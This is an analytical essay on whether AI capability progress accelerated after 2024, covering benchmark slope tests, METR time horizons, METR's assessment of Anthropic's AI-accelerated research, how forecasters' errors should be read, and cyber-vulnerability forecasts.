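On real data, the program put the breakpoint in spring 2024 and found a slope ratio of 1.95. This is just under the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so it did not count as a detection. Missing the threshold this narrowly means very little, because if the pace had exactly doubled, even a long and precise record would give an estimate below 2 about half the time.

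A forecaster who extended the trend in the same data in September 2024 would have noticed a directional error over the following year, because their forecasts would have been slightly too low. Every model that set a record after that date was a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Ho and colleagues chose the date because it came just before those models arrived, so the example shows what a missed change looks like but not how often one happens.

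Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a different test, judging each growth curve by its forecasts. The analysts fitted eight curves to the early part of a record, measured how well each predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This guards against favoring a flexible curve that fits past data closely but forecasts badly. The eight included a straight line, a line with a possible break, and several curves that bend upwards, one of which reaches infinity at a finite date.

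They applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, an index built from the WeirdML V2 set of machine-learning tasks, and the length of task that models can complete. On three of the four, progress had sped up compared with a straight line fitted from 2023. The best forecasts on those three used one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

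WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models on that test get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for much. But there is only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily have gone undetected.

By 2026 it was clear that reasoning models had done well, so separating them from other models was an obvious choice. A forecaster choosing curves in early 2024 might not have thought of it. Some of the upward-bending curves were also nearly as accurate, so Epoch AI's comparison is good evidence of acceleration but can't show whether the pace changed once or has been rising all along. Those possibilities imply very different forecasts for 2027.

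### Could the measures share a flaw?

Three measures that agree are weaker evidence if the same problem can distort them all. The ECI and the mathematics index both include FrontierMath, for example. All three accelerating measures also lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers can train on such tasks by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and the training rewards those that pass the check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on skills that are harder to check.

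Benchmarks and models also influence each other. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out that people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and that developers train models with existing benchmarks in mind. If developers started to concentrate on benchmarks in 2024, the index would rise faster even if models' usefulness grew at the same rate as before.

More frequent releases can also look like faster progress, because new records arrive sooner. Epoch AI checked for this by repeating its analysis in two ways, first using straight lines between releases to fill in the record for every day, and then including only the main numbered models from three companies. Its conclusions held in both cases. The WeirdML result also shows that the method does not detect acceleration in every dataset.

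Evidence from outside benchmarks would be better still. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. This suggests that the improvement is real, because customers do not pay for benchmark scores.

It is poor evidence that the pace has *changed*, however. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with revenue of 9 and triples it each year, while Anthropic starts with 1 and multiplies it by ten. Their combined revenue grows by a factor of 3.7 in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.9 in the third. Combined growth speeds up because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year, even though neither company's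 growth rate has changed.

The objection therefore weakens the claim of a general acceleration more than the claim that something changed. There is strong evidence that progress on checkable tasks has been faster since 2024.

### From a few points to a trend

The measure of task length comes from METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI systems. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. To estimate it, METR gives each model a set of tasks and fits a curve relating success to task length. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizons against release date. A straight line on this logarithmic scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

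METR's first study, in 2025, found that the length of tasks AI models can complete had doubled about every seven months. It also noted that the doubling time seemed to be four months for models from 2024 onwards. Ho and colleagues calculate this speedup as 7/4, or 1.75, close to their own estimate of 1.95. Because there were so few recent models, a careful reader in early 2025 could have treated the faster trend as only a possibility.

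In January 2026 METR revised the test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* now estimated growth of about ten times a year, compared with about three times before 2024. That is a doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven, so if anything, the 2025 data points that had suggested faster progress understated the change. METR changed the tasks as well as adding models, so some of the difference may come from the new measurement.

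The trend is much better established than any single point on it. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is about 11 times the bottom, which is roughly a year of progress at the new pace. The interval is wide mainly because of the tasks. There are only about 230 of them, ranging from one second of work upwards, and in a note on modelling assumptions, a METR researcher found that the choice of tasks affects the results more than the choice of analysis. METR (2026) includes this uncertainty in its intervals. All the models attempt the same tasks, so an unrepresentative set of long tasks would push the best models' horizons in the same direction.

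The trend's implications for the future are less clear. The analysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted several growth curves to METR's data. The curves matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. If so, the 2024 change would be a long but temporary boost.

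### Anthropic's break

The next sign of a change came from a single company, Anthropic, and pointed to a further acceleration. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced its own version of the capabilities index, the AECI, in the system card (a technical report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the AECI uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

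The card gave slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the breakpoint. A range this wide is typical when the evidence for a change comes mostly from the last model in the series. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, with a new model every three months, and the latest model scores 10 points above the trend. The slope ratio then depends on how many models come after the breakpoint.

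| Models after the breakpoint | Slope of a line through them (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 27 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 35 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 55 | 3.7 |

Only one model in this example departs from the old trend. If the next model fell back on that trend, the ratio would drop from 2.3 to 1.3. A ratio calculated just after a surprising result should therefore count for little until more models are released.

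Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, but attributed this to human research rather than help from AI. The card also reported that staff felt about four times as productive with the new model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted that figure, and calculated that a true fourfold gain would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. If that is right, either staff overestimated their gains or AI was already responsible for much of the speed-up.

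Claude Opus 4.7, the next model, was much weaker than Mythos Preview, which made a one-off jump look more likely. But Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Opus, so the two are not successive points in one series. Counting only record-setting models excludes Opus 4.7 and keeps the steep slope, while counting every major release includes it and gives a much lower slope. Both rules are reasonable, and in spring 2026 the answer to whether the pace had changed depended on which one an analyst had picked.

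Anthropic then changed the measurement as well, calculating the AECI for Claude Opus 4.8 from 11 evaluations instead of 25. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* found that this shifted all the earlier models' values slightly. Anyone combining old and new published values could still have mistaken the shifts for a change in pace.

In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, assessed a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February, before Mythos. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. Six months later, METR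 concluded that such a speedup was probably happening.

### METR's estimate

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

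Anthropic's safety policy gave it a reason to care about the difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy sets a threshold of twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. With a threshold like this, a small difference in an uncertain estimate can change the answer from no to yes, as it could have when Ho and colleagues found 1.95 against a threshold of 2.

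METR's staff then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, as Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures that METR published on 5 November:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times |
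| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The confidence interval accounts for noise but not for the choice of analysis method. The range across methods is wider and reaches almost to 1, so a sceptic could choose an analysis in which little has changed. METR's overall judgement is narrower at the low end because METR also used internal evidence that Anthropic did not allow it to publish.

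These results lower the top of the April range of 1.86 to 4.3. A pace four times the old one, which was theoretically possible with a late breakpoint, is now very unlikely. The results fit the low end well, as one would expect if a single strong model had exaggerated a real change. Opus 4.7 was a poor guide to what came next.

Estimates based on the AECI rose through the autumn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 from a later card for a Haiku model, and METR's 1.9. This sequence adds little to the latest figure, though two upward revisions in a row could look like a directional error in themselves. Each estimate reuses most of the data behind the one before, and the first was only a lower limit.

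### A jump, a faster pace or both

You can't tell a one-time jump from a faster pace by fitting a straight line to a year of data. If models are released evenly through the year and the index jumps by J points halfway through, the fitted line will be 1.5 × J points a year too steep. On the AECI, dprkay gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. A single mid-year jump of 9 points would produce the whole difference.

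The models that came after Mythos Preview can help distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting increase in pace, because a jump leaves the later slope unchanged. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. METR's data also included unreleased models, which kept improving too fast to fit that explanation. Anyone outside the company who tested for a change using only public releases would have had less evidence and might reasonably have concluded that the jump was a one-off.

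Even so, there may have been a jump as well as a faster trend. When dprkay refitted METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the faster trend ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. In separate fits, the recent Opus models were improving by 34.8 points a year and the Mythos models by 27 to 29. Opus can't keep improving faster than Mythos for long, since the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. One explanation is that the Opus models were catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs.

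A jump plus growth about 1.6 times as fast as before seems the best reading of the public chart, though it rests on few models with wide error bars. It also gives a more cautious forecast. From the same starting point, growth of 24 points a year (1.6 times 15) puts the index 5 points lower after a year than growth of 29.

### Why the pace changed

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks that other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, and is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause it. This is consistent with part of Anthropic's April argument, since human research may well have started the acceleration even if AI now sustains most of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5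 Timelines Update* that METR's figures mean AI by itself makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

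A partial check is to calculate how much faster algorithms would have to improve to explain a speedup. Progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Algorithms contributed about 0.3 of that, though this estimate is very uncertain, and compute contributed the other 0.25. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, total progress can double to 1.1 units a year only if algorithms contribute 0.85, or 2.8 times as much as before.

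Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their work doesn't speed up discoveries by the same factor. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which means the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in algorithms. An algorithmic gain of 2.8 therefore requires a labour gain of about 8, within Cotra's range of 4 to 9. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, the required gain is perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12. This is close enough to give METR's explanation some support, but it is the kind of self-report that METR criticised in May.

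In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, arguing that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, since Anthropic's models showed no break that year. Anthropic's own break came in late 2025, was about the same size and is visible in the public ECI. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's break, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's break could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

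If OpenAI had already accelerated in 2024, adding its models would raise the earlier pace and so lower the ratio. This would also help to explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR itself suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The rival account is simple and fits the public data, but it can be right only if METR misjudged the unpublished evidence. It also explains the start of the acceleration better than its persistence, and METR largely agrees with it about the start. METR's explanation therefore seems more likely for the current pace, though this is much less certain than the acceleration itself.

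An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to settle whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold. Cotra concludes that it has, while the company said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges the catastrophic risk from July's models low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

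The two explanations predict different trends. If Anthropic has merely caught up with a training method, its index should continue along a straight line of roughly 29 points a year, and OpenAI, which has already gained from the method, should not speed up again. If AI assistance is the main cause, better models should make research faster still, so both companies' lines should bend upwards. If Anthropic's pace rose by half, to about 44 points a year, its index would be only 4 points above the straight line after three months, less than half the size of the jump that could have misled analysts in 2026. After a year it would be about 15 points above.

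## Forecasters' record on AI progress

People have published numerical forecasts of AI for long enough that we can study their errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts from the last 18 months. Superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

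Almost everyone's forecasts were too low. The record would look the same whether the world had changed or most forecasters had always been too cautious about AI.

### The record by group

Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. Its 339 experts come from universities, industry and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

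| Question | Forecast (median, except in the last row) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems in 2026 | Experts 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
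| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standard | AI researchers about 2054 | Apparently 2026 |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3% likely, experts 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |

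The Olympiad forecasts date from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* also scores the tournament's forecasts for three tests of language models. Across these four AI questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

The date of 2054 comes from a December 2024 survey by the research project AI Impacts, described in its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, 21 months after the survey, AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

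A low forecast on this subject may still turn out to be correct because of how the question defines a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave AI only a 2% chance of solving a prize problem by 2027 but 40% by 2030. The body that awards the prizes waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution, so a 2026 proof can't count until 2028. Mayland's 2% was therefore a good forecast for the question as defined, but it is weak evidence of his view of AI.

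According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro just after the survey closed in December 2025, matching the median expert's forecast for 2030. This looked like weaker evidence at first because, as a reader pointed out, the test set had only 15 problems, of which the model had solved five. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get at least five right about 5% of the time, and the best of several such models would do so more often. Todd's figure of 53% would be eight problems out of 15, which the same model would reach by luck less than once in 2,000 tries.

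Tallies like this one also overstate the share of underestimates when they include questions whose deadlines have not arrived. A record score can only rise, so a forecast can be proved too low years before its deadline but can't be proved too high until then. Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 was still open in October. It is the only forecast in the article that Todd thinks may prove too optimistic.

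How accurate company leaders appear depends on how their predictions are scored. Todd says someone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions as correct. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the unsigned site collects the loudest public predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. It also gives no credit for a prediction that comes true a few months late.

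### Forecasts that held or were too high

Early in 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey run by AI Digest. Most of those with experience in AI were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

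| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
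| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | −1.4 points |

Five of the seven errors are positive. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time, so there is no sign of a directional error. Part of the large revenue miss came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. With the right figure, respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $19 billion, still far too low.

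*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace by February 2026. An update in July raised the estimate to about 75%. Soon afterwards, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from the same group, gave a range of 70% to 90%.

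The errors behind those figures went in both directions. The scenario predicted that SWE-bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, well above the $38 billion the scenario predicted for the largest company. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the authors intended, or 0.66 times the pace of the one they published by mistake.

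The rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% is poor evidence that progress sped up in 2026. The later calculation excluded older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow. The averaging method also matters. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%.

Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by 2026, and they were right. They may have been right less because they understood AI than because they tend to expect little change, which works well for slow-moving quantities. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicts no change. The same habit would make a forecaster's FrontierMath predictions far too low.

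### Opposite errors about the same world

FrontierMath allows a clean comparison between two groups of forecasters. The AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel that August, forecast 32% for the end of 2026. Most of the panel's forecasts were even lower, although its members had more recent information and a later deadline than the AI Digest's respondents.

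Both groups forecast the same scores, so a change in AI progress can't explain why one missed and the other didn't. Subtracting one group's error on a question from the other's cancels the outcome and leaves only the difference between their forecasts. That difference comes from their models, whether those are equations or assumptions about how AI develops.

A regime change should instead move everyone's errors in the same direction, as it would if three forecasters had different biases and the change raised outcomes by 10 points more than any of them expected.

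| Forecaster | Average error before the change | Average error after it |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | +10 | +20 |
| Unbiased | 0 | +10 |
| Bold | −10 | 0 |

The clearest sign of a change in the world is that a forecaster who used to be right starts to miss, as in the middle row. If several such forecasters using different methods start to miss at the same time, a change in the world is the most likely explanation. The bold forecaster now looks excellent, but this is partly luck. The cautious forecaster's positive errors are not evidence of a change unless they grow.

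Most groups of AI forecasters belong in the cautious row. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, in 2021, and that entrants in a follow-up contest for 2023 were too low again. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament were also too low. These forecasters were therefore already underestimating progress before the acceleration of 2024, and a long-standing bias would produce another round of positive errors. Their errors may have grown since, but the questions have changed too much to tell.

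The bias is also specific to AI. Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that accuracy also varies by subject within AI forecasting. The technical forecasts in a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, later an author of *AI 2027*, held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026, but they still compete with one another.

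Revenue comes closest to a joint miss. The AI Digest's respondents, LEAP's superforecasters and *AI 2027* all forecast too little of it, despite having very different expectations of AI. But nobody has shown that these forecasters predicted revenue accurately before 2024. Growth in combined revenue can also speed up, as noted earlier, without any company growing faster.

The errors of a fixed rule, such as extending a straight line, are better evidence of a change than the errors of human forecasters, because people change their methods between surveys, while the rule's errors before and after a suspected change are directly comparable. Using a rule sacrifices little accuracy, since even the median forecast in the 2022 tournament did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

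### Why twenty misses may count as two

Suppose a forecaster answers 20 questions about AI and guesses too low on all of them. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the probability of all 20 being in the same direction would be about 1 in 500,000. But the errors may not be independent, because one strong new model can raise the scores on many benchmarks within weeks. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld are strongly related to those on the survey's other three benchmarks.

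If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n errors is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times the variance of a single error. With independent errors it would be 1/n. The effective sample size is therefore:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between questions | 5 questions | 20 questions | 100 questions |
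|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

However many questions there are, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors on different questions. This is because questions about the same year's models are affected by the same surprise. Autocorrelation over time, by contrast, usually fades as errors get further apart, so a longer record keeps adding information.

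Correlation also makes the signs of the errors much weaker evidence. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, each is the sum of a surprise common to all 20 questions and an equally variable one specific to that question. All 20 errors are positive only if the common surprise, with its sign reversed, is lower than every individual surprise. The probability of this is 1/21, because any of the 21 numbers is equally likely to be the lowest. The probability that all 20 errors have the same sign, positive or negative, is therefore 2/21, or nearly 10%. Four or five independent errors with the same sign would be about as unlikely.

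Asking more people doesn't solve the problem. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to the experts' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement among them. If the experts are about as uncertain as they should be, the unknown outcome accounts for 49% of the variance of each expert's error. The outcome is the same for everyone, so two experts' errors on one question have a correlation of about 0.49. The errors of all 339 experts on that question carry about as much information as two independent errors. If the experts are overconfident, their errors carry even less.

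Nobody has measured the correlation between the questions in Todd's tally, and 0.5 is only a plausible value. But FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and the Millennium Prize Problems all concern mathematics or programming, so several of those misses probably share a cause. Revenue is more independent evidence.

### When an update was warranted

AI progress sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was still unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025.

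METR's early estimates had time horizons doubling every seven months on the old trend and every four months on the new one. Over the 21 months from the end of March 2025 to the end of 2026, horizons would grow 8-fold on the old trend and 38-fold on the new one. A forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale is 17-fold, which is wrong by a factor of 2.2 whichever trend holds. For someone who considered both trends equally likely, it was reasonable to accept that error to avoid a much larger one.

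New models should then have moved the forecast away from the halfway point. Suppose a record-setting model appears every two months, records scatter around the trend by about half a doubling (a factor of 1.4), and each new record lands exactly on the faster trend.

| Months after March 2025 | New trend divided by old trend | Probability of the faster trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 52% |
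| 4 | 1.3 | 61% |
| 6 | 1.6 | 78% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 99% |

On these assumptions, a forecast near the halfway point was still defensible in August 2025 but not by December, which fits the timing of Todd's correction. If the scatter were a full doubling, however, the probability after eight months would be only 67%, and staying near the halfway point into 2026 would have been reasonable.

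Todd admits to a second mistake, unrelated to the pace of progress. On a benchmark where scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. Anyone who adds a fixed number of points each year will underestimate scores on such a benchmark by a growing margin, even if progress is steady. Growing errors therefore indicate a change in slope only if the forecaster had the shape of the curve right.

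Most of the LEAP panel seems to have updated much later than Todd. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when its survey opened on 20 April 2026. Doubling every seven months would bring that to 3.4 hours at the end of the year, which was the median expert's forecast. Doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in January, would bring it to 7.5 hours. Experts may have reached 3.4 hours by some other reasoning, but their forecast allowed for almost none of the faster growth that had begun two years earlier. Todd forecast 6 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

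Superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more than experts had, did change their minds more on a broader question. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, panelists twice rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

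In two posts from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a forecaster first revised towards slower AI progress and then towards faster progress. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought unusually fast progress. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that two models then beat the author's expectations. The author treated this as mostly normal variation, but updated further when the next models also beat expectations.

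Waiting for the second surprise was reasonable only because the forecast had been revised after the first. After a one-off jump, every later model will beat the old forecast, so repeated misses against it add little evidence. A miss against the revised forecast is new evidence that progress has also become faster.

Another way to update *AI 2027* is to keep its scenario but slow it down. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* calculates that companies would reach an "automated coder", an AI they would rather keep than their human programmers, in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace and in early 2028 at 60%. This method uses every graded prediction, but it assumes that the ratio of actual to predicted pace stays constant. If AI speeds up research less than the scenario supposes, progress will fall further behind the scenario each year.

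By November 2026, forecasters were moving their dates earlier at around the same time. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration on 5 November, and groups that revised their forecasts after reading it were responding to the same evidence, so several such revisions in one month would not independently confirm one another.

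## Risk models built on data from before current AI

A risk model estimates how often something harmful will happen and how much damage it will do. Many rely on *pre-frontier data*, meaning data from before current AI systems could affect the outcome.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into the companies that an insurer covers, and 2% succeed. The insurer's records show 20 losses a year, so its model predicts 20 for next year. If AI lets criminals make three times as many attempts and helps defenders halve the success rate, there will be 30 losses. If AI only helps defenders halve the success rate, there will be 10. The model predicts 20 in both cases because it relies on a single number that combines what attackers and defenders could do when the old losses happened. Adding more years of old records would make that number more precise, but it still wouldn't reflect what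 AI has changed. A model with a trend has the same problem because it assumes losses will keep growing at the old rate.

Cyber risk is a good place to look for such errors, because AI can already do much of an attacker's work and new figures appear every month.

### Forecasts of disclosed vulnerabilities

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. When someone reports one, an authorised organisation gives it a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, forecasts how many entries the catalogue will gain each year.

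FIRST's last three forecasts of the yearly number of CVEs have all been low. The 2024 forecast was more than 6,000 too low, according to digit.fyi. BetaNews' *Record-breaking number of vulnerabilities predicted for 2025* (2025) reports that FIRST predicted 41,000 to 50,000 for 2025. The total was 48,150, above the middle of that range. For 2026, the median forecast was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the count had reached 97,664 or 100,222 by mid-November, depending on who was counting.

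Three errors would all have the same sign by chance a quarter of the time, so the size of the latest error is stronger evidence than their shared sign. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, counted 57,883 new entries in the first eight months of 2026. If the pace since then continues, the year will end at about 123,000, above the top of FIRST's interval.

Forecasts revised during the year were also too low. In May, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) projected 65,632 CVEs for the year. By late September, experts were projecting 96,000 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The count passed both figures with at least six weeks of the year left.

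Gamblin's monthly comparison shows how the errors began:

| Month of 2026 | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3,338 | 4,283 | +28% |
| February | 3,320 | 4,420 | +33% |
| March | 3,651 | 5,930 | +62% |
| April | 3,564 | 5,660 | +59% |

Over the four months, the actual count of 20,293 entries was 46.3% above forecast. But the monthly forecasts used for that comparison add up to only 43,757 for the year, well below FIRST's published median. Spreading that median over the year in the same proportions gives about 18,800 entries for the four months, and the actual count was only 8% above that. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, gives the 46.3% alongside the higher median, so a reader could easily think it was measured against that median.

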